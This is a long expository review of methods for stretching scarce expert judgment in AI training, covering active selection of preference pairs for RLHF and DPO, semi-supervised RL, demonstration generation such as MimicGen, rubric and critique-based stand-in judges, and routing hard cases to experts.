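A language model can write any number of candidate answers, but an expert can compare only a few, so choosing the right pairs could save time. In early work, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that well-chosen pairs led to high performance with far fewer queries. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws a random reward for each answer from a range of plausible values and picks the answer with the highest. It then draws again to pick a second answer, so both are candidates for the best one. The experiments updated only the reward model, not the language model.

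Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether selection works. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained models with DPO and found that standard selection rules did worse than random selection, while rules that pair a good answer with a bad one did much better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from selection, which took about 20 times as long to run as random selection. All three used simulated labellers.

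### Updating the model after every batch

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. Their simulated labeller was a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers in a pair and chose one at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. They compared four methods:

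- **Offline training** collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting model, then trains a reward model and finally the policy.
- **Periodic training** retrains both after every 25,600 comparisons and uses the new policy to write the next answers.
- **Online training** makes a small update to both after every 64 comparisons. The labeller compares two answers picked at random from 16.
- **Information-directed exploration** is online training with selected pairs.

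The last method works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. A set of 100 small networks predicts the labeller's choice for every pair.
3. For each prompt, the program asks about the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.
4. The 64 answers update the reward model and the small networks.
5. The reward model scores the policy's answers. The policy then learns from the pair the labeller compared and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
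6. The policy also practises on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

The selection rule in step 3 is the disagreement rule that sometimes did worse than random selection in 2017, but it now uses 100 networks instead of three. One of the paper's examples shows how it can help. The prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Asking a labeller to compare the first pair would waste a question. Random selection from one model's answers will sometimes produce near-identical pairs like this, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding them.

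Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then got much worse. In the basic update, the push on an answer is the reward model's predicted chance that it wins, minus one half. If the better answer has a 70% chance of winning, it gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small constant to both pushes, which prevented the collapse without slowing learning. With a constant of 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15.

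The tenfold saving compares the full method with offline training, which takes all its answers from the starting model and doesn't select pairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Online training with random pairs is the fair control for selection. It did much better than offline training but not as well as the full method, so both continuous updating and selection contributed. Asghari and colleagues plot the results but don't quantify each contribution. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also interprets the plots as showing that plain online and periodic training help but don't match the full method.

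The study is also less informative about periodic training than it seems. The tenfold saving is calculated at 20,000 comparisons, but the periodic method did not replace the starting model until 25,600. The results at 20,000 therefore can't show how much a team would gain by retraining more often, such as after every 1,000 comparisons. The paper notes that shorter periods work better but require more computing.

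The larger claim, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the results of each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The win rate is the average chance that the labeller prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's, n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted numbers. Extending the curves suggests that a million comparisons collected with the efficient method would match a billion collected offline, which is 5,000 times the largest number tested. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000-fold at a million, each doubling of the efficient method's data would have to multiply the matching amount of offline data by about 4.5. The tenfold gain was measured, at least for this labeller, but the 1,000-fold gain is too speculative to plan a budget around.

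### Pairing a good answer with a bad one

Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the rule for choosing pairs of answers. They took about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and had 30 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each one. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule then picked one pair per prompt. Another large language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was labelled as the preferred one.

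Suppose three answers have these estimated rewards:

| Answer | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 to 1.0 |

A rule called InfoMax selects the pair of answers whose comparison has the most uncertain result. Answer A's chance of beating B could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, while its chance of beating C is between 86% and 96%, so InfoMax selects A and B. Double Thompson sampling selects the same pair because A and B are the only answers that could be the best.

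The two new rules instead select pairs with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB subtracts the bottom of one answer's range from the top of another's and picks the pair with the largest difference. The difference is 3.2 for A and C but 0.6 for A and B. Double reversed Thompson sampling, or DRTS, draws a random value from each answer's range and takes the answer with the highest value, then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest. It would always choose C as the bad answer and choose A as the good one about seven times in eight.

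The researchers used each set of pairs to train the same eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The DPO column below shows the average gain on four benchmarks, from a starting score of 0.506. The last column shows the gain on a test of reward models, from a starting score of 0.290.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average quality gap | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
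|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (a safe choice and its closest rival) | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Judge every answer, take best and worst | 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large model against small one | 0 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

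With DPO, the three standard rules produced at most half the gain of random selection, while the two quality-gap rules produced more than twice the gain. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the quality-gap rules beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The improvement was largest on a benchmark of chat answers, but DRTS's average gain on the other three benchmarks was still more than double that of random selection.

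The likely reason is that DPO learns directly from the pair, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. If both answers are good, it makes a good answer less probable and learns little. Close pairs also produce more wrong labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would choose the worse answer 45% of the time when comparing A with B, compared with 8% for A and C.

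This reverses the ranking given by the measures used to choose informative questions. The program can already predict with 92% confidence that A will beat C, so the expert's answer carries at most 0.39 bits, while the answer about A and B could carry 0.99. The best pairs for DPO are those where the expert's answer is least surprising, so it is unclear whether DPO needs the expert at all.

The last row of the table suggests that it sometimes doesn't. The method in that row always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It requires no judgments and had the highest DPO score, but it did much worse than random selection for training a reward model. Its results also fell sharply with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.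 Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of its pairs. In a specialist field, the larger model may also not give the better advice.

For reward models, selection mattered much less, and any advantage over random selection was small. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise, so InfoMax and random selection were effectively tied. DRTS and DeltaUCB looked better in the main experiment, but when the researchers repeated the process five times, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as random selection's 0.278 from a single run. On three other collections of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random selection by 0.02 to 0.04, and DRTS beat it on two of the three. Matching the full dataset's performance took about 40,000 selected pairs, a much smaller saving than with DPO.

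The DPO result held up better over the five repeats. DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, slightly less than in the main experiment but still more than double the 0.046 from random selection. The drop may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each selection rule and kept the best, while random selection had no settings to tune. The standard rules were tuned the same way but still did worse than random selection.

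### When random selection was good enough

Oh and colleagues used online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labellers were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

The selection rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's output is most uncertain. From the response pairs for those prompts, it then picks the ones with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward.

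Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, labeller and model, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. It did better in all six comparisons with GPT-5 labellers. With the full-size GPT-5 as the labeller, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, while the one trained on selected pairs did so 49.0% of the time, which is no improvement.

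In some settings, selecting pairs seemed to protect the model from damage. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with random pairs, its average score on general benchmarks fell by about 12 percentage points with one labeller and 10 with another. With selected pairs, the score barely changed. However, the three runs behind each average differed widely, since some runs collapsed and others didn't. The protection was also unreliable, as Llama-3.2-3B lost nine points with selected pairs and gained one with random pairs when trained on the instruction-following task with one labeller.

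Each cycle of asking and updating took 181 seconds with selection and 9 without. This is a large slowdown if a program supplies the labels, but three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved a lawyer even one ten-minute comparison. Selection was not worth the extra time here because it did not reliably save any comparisons.

The rule also has two weaknesses that may explain some of this. The policy and the reference policy start out identical, so every answer has an implied reward of zero at first and the second stage has nothing to rank. The uncertainty formula, as written, also sums over the whole answer without dividing by length, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. This doesn't matter with a simulated labeller, but an expert would have more to read.

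### Why the results differ

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learns from the answers | A reward model, which then trains the policy | A policy trained with DPO, or a reward model | A policy trained with DPO |
| Source of candidate answers | The current policy | 30 different models | The current policy |
| What the rule selects | A pair for every prompt | A pair for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
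| Preferred pairs | Most disagreement | Largest predicted gap (best result) | Largest gap in implied reward |
| Main comparison | Offline training | Random pairs | Random pairs |
| Largest model trained | 9 billion parameters | 8 billion | 7 billion |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold gain against offline training, while the other two studies compared selected pairs with random ones under otherwise similar conditions. The tenfold figure therefore combines the benefit of selection with the benefit of continuous updating.

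Whether the answers train a reward model or the policy itself explains much of the remaining difference in results. In the Google DeepMind method, a labelled pair doesn't have to be useful for training the policy, because it trains a reward model that can then score any number of other pairs. The method selects uncertain pairs for labelling but trains the policy on pairs with a large gap in score. With DPO, the same pair has to be both worth labelling and useful for training the policy. This explains why uncertainty-based selection could help Asghari and colleagues and hurt Melikidze and colleagues. It doesn't explain why InfoMax also didn't clearly beat random selection when Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, which was somewhat better than offline training but not competitive with their main method. Oh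 and colleagues may therefore have been working with a less efficient procedure.

A program can't find a large quality gap if all the candidate answers are equally good. When Melikidze and colleagues used only their 15 largest models, DRTS did substantially worse. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did about as well as all 30. A team using quality-gap selection should therefore include answers from some weak models. A varied pool may also make random selection stronger for training reward models, because two answers from different models are less likely to be near copies than two from the same model. That could be why uncertainty-based selection gained little in that setting.

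Oh and colleagues selected prompts as well as pairs, whereas the other two studies asked one question about every prompt. This difference is a more convincing explanation for why random selection did well than Oh and colleagues' own suggestion that the current policy's answers are already informative. Asghari and colleagues also used the current policy's answers and still benefited from selection.

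Choosing prompts seems to bring only small gains. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generated five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would beat each of the others. The variance of these probabilities is zero if all the answers are equally good, because every probability is 50%, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if most of the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. The researchers proved that the size of a DPO update can't exceed a multiple of the cube root of a similar variance, so training on prompts whose answers are all alike can't change the policy much. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points in length-adjusted win rate.

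Guo and colleagues also report that the top 10% of prompts gave a higher win rate than the whole dataset (37.0% versus 36.4%). They didn't test a random 10% for comparison, so we can't tell whether selection was responsible. They describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback is a collection of AI feedback.

Some selection rules can also fail for reasons unrelated to DPO. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analysed VPO, a method that favours answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed point of reference. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. If A is the point of reference and hasn't come up yet, B and C both remain uncertain relative to it, so the policy keeps producing them. But the labeller then compares B with C, which gives no information about A. Li and Yan proved that in such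 a case the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying well below the best possible result for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If r/β is 10, that is about 11,000 questions. To fix this, they compare an answer from the newest policy with one from the previous policy.

The strength of the starting model is the least convincing explanation. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models have already learned so much that selection can improve them little, and they did see the clearest benefit in a small model. But Asghari and colleagues trained a larger model than any of theirs. No model trained in these studies had more than nine billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether selection would help today's largest models.

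### What simulated labellers leave out

If people behaved like the Google DeepMind simulator and took two minutes per comparison, the tenfold gain would reduce the work from about 6,670 hours to 670. But selection changes which questions people see, which can change how long each one takes. If a random pair takes two minutes and a selected pair takes three because it is harder to judge, selection has to cut the number of questions by more than a third to save any time. Quality-gap pairs could be quicker than average because the choice is clear, though this would save little time on long answers. None of the three studies measured how selection affects the time per question.

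Continuous updating also affects when people have to work. The physician with six hours for 180 comparisons would need a little over two hours to answer one batch of 64 and would not complete three batches. The computer would be idle most of the time. A large team could finish a batch in minutes, but its members would all have to be available at the same time. The savings in these studies appeared with thousands of comparisons, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with a few hundred.

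The results also depend on the labeller. In the Google DeepMind study, the same simulator supplied the training answers and scored the final models, so a policy that learned the simulator's quirks would score higher than people would rate it. The Weekly Salt considers the evidence solid for a saving within the simulator, but much weaker for a saving with real labellers. The labeller in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human judgments 62.7% of the time on one test. People also disagree with each other on such questions, so the remaining 37.3% isn't an error rate, but a person's answers could well rank the rules differently. That study did, however, evaluate its models on separate benchmarks.

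It is hard to find trials that compare selected and random pairs using real people's preferences between language-model answers. In the robot study that compared information gain with volume removal, nobody answered random questions. The closest test with human labels, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), compared four selection rules for training programs to detect hate speech on TikTok, a task in which people label single items instead of comparing answers. None reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or language models. The best rule, which picks the items whose labels are most uncertain, scored highest in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by small margins.

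### A pilot before paying for selection

Suppose the hospital plans to collect 5,000 comparisons at two minutes each, which would take about 167 hours of physicians' time. A pilot could use about 21 of those hours.

1. A physician spends one hour comparing 30 pairs, each with an answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, without knowing which is which. If the physician prefers the strong model's answer in 28 or more, the hospital can probably label most such pairs without an expert. This is mainly useful for DPO.
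2. The team draws 400 prompts at random and splits them into two equal groups. The current model writes 16 answers to each, and a program removes near copies. For DPO, the team adds answers from a few weaker models.
3. In the first group, the program picks a random pair for each prompt. In the second, it picks the pair with the largest predicted quality gap for DPO, or the pair with the most disagreement for a reward model.
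4. The physicians answer the questions in eight batches of 50, with both groups mixed together. They don't know which group a question belongs to. The software records how long each answer takes, and the program updates its predictions between batches.
5. The team trains one set of models on each group, using the same number of minutes of answers from each, not the same number of answers. It repeats the training at least three times, because Oh and colleagues found large differences between runs.
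6. The physicians make 200 more comparisons to test the results.

Removing near copies from the random questions makes them a stronger baseline than the one Asghari and colleagues used. This takes almost no effort, and if it removes most of the advantage of selected questions, the hospital doesn't need a more complicated rule for choosing them.

The test should match what the hospital is training. With DPO, the physicians compare one reply from each model on new prompts. The margin of error for 200 comparisons is about seven percentage points. If the model trained on selected questions wins 53% of them, that could easily be luck, while 60% probably isn't.

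To compare a reward model trained on selected pairs of answers with one trained on random pairs, the team has the physicians choose the better answer in a new set of random pairs and checks which model predicted their choices better. The comparison depends only on the pairs where exactly one model was right. If the model trained on selected pairs was right on 30 of those and the other on 15, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A split of 25 to 20 would arise by chance more than half the time.

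To estimate the saving, the team can retrain the random group's model on 100, 150 and 200 answers and see which version performs as well as the selected group's model trained on 100. If the version trained on 150 does, selection saves a third of the questions. If both kinds of question also take equally long to answer, selection saves about 56 hours over the whole project, worth about $6,100 at the $110 an hour that Mercor reportedly paid on average. Selection saves money overall only if building and running the selection program costs less than that.

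The 400 training comparisons remain useful whichever method does better, so the only extra time is the first hour and the test, which together take less than eight hours. Even that would exceed the whole budget of a project with only 180 comparisons. Such a project should remove near-duplicates, choose pairs at random and spend the time on the answers.

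## Using each expert judgment on many more cases

Expert time is also more useful when each answer can be applied to cases the expert never sees. A reward model does this when it scores an attempt that nobody has judged. Easily collected measurements, data from older tasks, stored recordings and language models can all help apply an answer to more cases, but they can also spread a mistake to just as many.

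### A true reward in only a few episodes

Christiano called the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The policy has to do well in every episode, or attempt at the task, but it receives its true reward in only a few. An ordinary algorithm would learn only from those few, while a semi-supervised one also uses the unscored episodes, which show how the environment responds to the policy's actions and often include signals that are easier to obtain, such as a camera check. The 2017 system fits this description because Christiano and colleagues gave it human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

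The expert's few scores show how far to trust the cheap signal. In the earlier example of a camera that rates folds, an expert's scores for a random few corrected the camera's average for all of them. How much expert time this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the two kinds of score. If camera scores are plentiful and the developer scales them to fit the expert's as well as possible, estimating a policy's average quality to a given precision takes about

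(1 − ρ²) × the number of expert scores needed without the camera

With a correlation of 0.9, 19 expert scores are as useful as 100 would be without the camera. With a correlation of 0.5, 75 are needed, so a mediocre signal saves little expert time. The correlation can also fall once the policy trains on the camera's scores, because the policy may find folds that get high scores from the camera but not from the expert.

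The true reward is sometimes available only in certain places. For example, a laboratory may have sensors that track every object, while a kitchen has none. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn and colleagues (2017) treated the policy's own experience in places with a reward as demonstrations of good behaviour, and used these demonstrations to infer the goal in places without one. This worked better than training a network to predict the reward directly.

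### Data from earlier tasks

Data from teaching a robot to open windows and drawers should help it learn to open doors. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used comparisons from ten earlier tasks to find a good starting point for a reward model. They searched for parameters that would give accurate predictions on any of the earlier tasks after a few training steps on a handful of comparisons. On a new task, they reset the model to this starting point after every batch of comparisons and retrained it on all the comparisons collected so far. A version that continued training without resetting did worse.

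On six new simulated tasks, the method used a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used to learn each task from scratch. It still reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that many comparisons. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds each, these would take a person about 28 hours, while a twentieth as many would take 83 minutes.

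A program gave all these answers. It also used the known rewards of the ten earlier tasks to label their data. A team without known rewards could assume that the policy trained for each earlier task does better on that task than policies trained for other tasks. Otherwise, people would have to judge the earlier data first, which would reduce the saving.

Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method with human answers on four simpler problems. It generally did better than PEBBLE, but people struggled to answer the questions on which the reward models' predictions differed most, because the two clips often looked identical. The researchers let them skip such questions and added more random ones. The reward model could also be wrong because of what it had learned from the earlier tasks. The robot could close a door just by slamming its arm into it, but the reward model rewarded it for grasping the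 handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the old ones.

### Judging old recordings

Comparisons usually require new attempts at the task, which can be slow or dangerous on a real machine. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) instead showed the expert pairs of clips from existing recordings. They then used the learned reward to score every moment in the recordings and trained the policy on them without any new attempts.

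In a simple maze, 15 comparisons brought the policy close to the performance of one trained with the true reward for all one million recorded steps, but 15 were not enough in a larger maze. The recordings do not have to show the desired behaviour from start to finish. One set contained only trips between random points, but the policy learned to circle the maze anticlockwise by joining parts of different trips. All six people in a pilot study successfully taught this behaviour. However, the policy can't learn a movement that appears nowhere in the recordings.

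The researchers also found that claims about saving expert time can mislead, because on many standard tests, replacing every reward with zero barely affected the policy. With expert recordings of a simulated running animal, the policy scored 493 with no reward information and 468 with the true reward. The algorithms were largely copying good behaviour, so even a useless reward model would have looked efficient. A team can check for this by training once with a constant reward before asking the expert anything.

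### One demonstration, a thousand variations

Demonstrations can go further too, because much of a demonstration concerns where an object happened to be. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, separated the movement from the location:

1. A person records about ten demonstrations of a task.
2. The program cuts each one into segments that involve a single object, such as grasping a mug and then placing it on a machine.
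3. It places the objects somewhere new and moves each segment so that the gripper keeps the same position relative to the object.
4. It adds a straight movement to the start of each segment, and the robot carries out the result.
5. The program keeps the attempt only if it succeeds.

Suppose that, viewed from above, the gripper started 10 cm to the left of a mug. If the mug has since moved and rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, the gripper has to start 10 cm below it in the same view. The program applies the mug's shift and rotation to every point in the segment.

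MT3, the system that learned 1,000 tasks in a day, uses similar geometry to replay a motion when it performs a task, while MimicGen uses it to generate training data. A policy trained on that data can react to what its cameras show. Mandlekar and colleagues generated more than 50,000 demonstrations across 18 tasks, mostly in simulation, from about 200 human demonstrations. Training on 1,000 generated demonstrations instead of the ten original human ones raised success from 19% to 98% on threading a needle and from 1% to 82% on a three-part assembly.

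Two hundred demonstrations generated from ten human ones worked about as well as 200 human ones. Starting from more human demonstrations made no significant difference, so on tasks like these the expert can probably stop after about ten. But the success rate on the three-part assembly fell to 13% when the objects could start in the widest range of positions. The program also needs the order of the steps and the location of each object.

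*HumanoidMimicGen* (Lin, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robots that walk. The program plans the walking separately and replays the person's movements once the robot is in position. On nine simulated tasks, policies trained on 1,000 generated variations of one human demonstration succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 48% for policies trained on 100 human demonstrations and 26% for policies trained on the original demonstration alone. A generated demonstration isn't necessarily as good as a human one, since the policies had ten times as many of them, but on these tasks one recording and a simulator did replace 100 recordings. Adding generated data to real recordings also improved policies on a real robot by 20%.

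In *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (2026), a person is recorded doing the task by hand instead of steering a robot. A program builds a simulation from the recording, and a scripted robot produces the demonstrations in that simulation.

These methods work only where the replayed movements often succeed. For *MESA* (2026), a collection of robot tests, people recorded 1,125 demonstrations across 80 single-arm tasks. The developers tried MimicGen after five demonstrations per task and used a 10% success rate as the cut-off for keeping a task. People recorded another 2,152 demonstrations for two-armed tasks such as handing over an object. Most robotics teams could use a similar five-demonstration trial to decide whether to keep the expert for another day.

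### Criteria that a model can apply

An expert can write down what makes a reply to a patient good, and a language model can apply those criteria, called a rubric, to any number of replies. This works for text, which can't be shifted and rotated like a gripper's path. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write such rubrics, because no program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good.

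Suppose a physician takes three and a half hours to write a rubric for one question and would need six minutes to grade each answer. The rubric saves time after 35 answers, and a training run can easily produce more than that for one question. A general rubric for all questions would start saving time sooner, but it has to leave out the details that matter in each case.

Pressure to work faster can undermine this saving. 凤凰网 describes a retail specialist whose job was to write questions a model would fail. As the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, the specialist began asking chatbots for help, which the companies forbid. If an expert writes criteria this way, the developer pays for expert judgment but may get another model's opinions.

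Experts can also comment on individual answers, which gives a model reasons as well as a verdict. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) used textual feedback to match a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on summaries with 20% of the samples. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes another method that learns from a small amount of human-written feedback and needs it only during training.

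### Training until the stand-in misleads

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, collected written comments from the expert repeatedly during training. A smaller model stands in for the expert and scores the policy's answers. Training pauses when the stand-in's scores keep rising but the expert's scores fall. The expert then comments on some of the policy's newest answers, the comments are used to improve the stand-in, and training resumes.

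The researchers tested this on two tasks whose results no program can check. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for AI safety research. Larger Claude models acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each answer and scoring it out of 100.

Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 scored answers. It raised quality by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which showed how much improvement was possible. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved and how many fewer expert judgments it used.

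| How the stand-in learned to judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| From rubrics based on the expert's comments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| From training on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| From training on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

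**Rubrics.** The expert model also wrote each rubric, after reading ten of its own critiques alongside the stand-in's. The program collected 20 candidate rubrics for the stories and kept the three that agreed best with the expert. Most of the roughly 3,000 expert judgments went into choosing between rubrics and checking whether quality had started to fall, and few into writing the rubrics. A small project could get the ten critiques from its expert, but not enough judgments for the checks.

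Rewriting the rubric after the first round brought little further improvement. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the original grading instructions, perhaps because Haiku was already a fairly good judge. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from such guidance.

Training on critiques worked much better, but it needed 3,000 to 20,000 critiques at the start. With too few, the stand-in for the story task agreed with the expert less than it had before training. The program then collected between 1,500 and 10,000 new critiques at regular intervals.

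The reasons in the critiques were essential. When the stand-in for the story task learned only from scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 training steps in every round, even though it had as many judgments as the version that used the most. Removing the scores but keeping the comments did no harm, so an expert who dislikes scoring stories can just explain what is wrong with them.

Fresh critiques also mattered. In one test, the researchers retrained the story-writing policy from scratch with stand-ins from different rounds. The second and third stand-ins could bring the policy to full performance, but the first, trained only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories, could not. The later stand-ins were also trained on more critiques in total, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of newer critiques from the effect of having more of them.

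With both the rubrics and the worked examples given to the stand-in, the program did as well by choosing answers for comment at random as by choosing those on which the stand-in's scores varied most or those on which the stand-in disagreed most with the expert. This agrees with the evidence from language models that random selection is hard to beat.

These results are promising for large projects, but the methods still require an enormous amount of expert time. If reading a story and writing a critique takes ten minutes, a physician with ten hours could write 60 critiques. Training directly on the expert's scores would take about 25,000 hours. Using 20 times fewer critiques would reduce that to 1,250 hours, and the rubric method would reduce it to 500.

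The expert model also judged the final answers, so a policy that had learned that model's quirks would still score well, as in the Google DeepMind study. In this study, the stand-in could copy those quirks and pass them on to the policy. If the expert is human, a second expert should judge the result. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so the exact savings could differ considerably elsewhere.

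### Sending the hard cases to an expert

A simpler approach is to let an AI model label everything and have an expert correct the difficult cases. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chatbot answers to check. At six minutes each, a physician would need 1,000 hours. If the physician checks only the 5% that are hardest for the model, the work takes 50 hours.

The saving is certain, but the quality depends on where the model's mistakes are, because the physician never sees an answer that the model labels wrongly but with confidence. Suppose the model mislabels 1,000 of the 10,000 answers. If 40% of the 500 hardest cases are mislabelled, the physician corrects 200 mistakes and 800 remain. Even if all 500 were mislabelled, another 500 mistakes would remain.

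Training on such labels can make the problem worse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with hidden answers. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and the most common answer served as the label. The models improved at first and then got sharply worse. When most solutions contained the same mistake, training rewarded it, so the mistake became more common and later labels became less accurate. Excluding the wrong labels prevented the decline.

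The researchers then revealed the true answers to 20% of the problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Labels used for training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers to a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers where the vote was most divided, votes for the rest | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
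| The researchers' method, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers to every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Obtaining a fifth of the true answers, chosen in either of the obvious ways, brought almost no benefit. Models trained only on those true answers did better than models that also used the votes, because the bad labels cancelled out the benefit of the good ones.

Divided votes are a poor guide to which problems need an expert's judgment. If seven solutions agree on a wrong answer and an eighth is right, training on the majority vote encourages the seven and discourages the eighth, the opposite of what it should do. Wang and colleagues measure this damage by the distance between the training signals that the vote and the true answer would produce. In this example the distance is 5.7, the largest possible for eight solutions. In a second problem, the solutions split four, two and two,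 and all are wrong. The true answer would only remove the misleading signal, so the distance is 2.8. But the second vote is far more divided, so a rule based on disagreement would send that problem to the expert instead of the first, where the vote does more damage.

CARE trains two small networks on the true answers it has already obtained. One predicts which votes are reliable, and the other predicts which unreliable votes would do the most damage. CARE keeps the most reliable votes, requests true answers for the most damaging cases and drops the rest. For the two larger models, it kept votes for a quarter of the problems, requested answers for a fifth and dropped more than half. The smallest model performed as well with 40% of the true answers as it did when trained on all of them.

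The labels came from an answer key, so the experiment doesn't include expert mistakes or disagreements. It also doesn't show that the method works for medical advice, where solutions can't easily be grouped by identical answers. The training set contained about 17,400 problems, so an expert would need almost 350 hours to provide a fifth of the answers at six minutes each. More generally, a team doesn't have to use every AI label, and dropping doubtful ones takes no expert time.

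The hospital should also keep part of the 50 hours for answers the model rates as easy. If the physician spends 40 hours on 400 hard cases and ten hours on 100 random answers from the remaining 9,600, the random sample will probably contain about nine mistakes, under the same assumptions as before. Correcting nine mistakes hardly changes the total, but if several involve the same error, such as ignoring a patient's other medicines, the physician can add a criterion for it and the model can recheck all 10,000 answers.

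## Deciding when to stop asking and checking the result

A project can waste expert time by asking questions long after the answers have stopped helping, or it can use every hour for training and have none left to test whether the system works. The hospital with ten hours of a physician's time kept one hour for testing, which is enough to catch a large failure but little else.

### When the best question isn't worth asking

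In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost as well as an information gain. The program looks for the question with the highest value of

information gain − cost

and stops when even the best value is negative. The cost can reflect the expert's time or how hard the question is to interpret, but the developer has to express it in bits.

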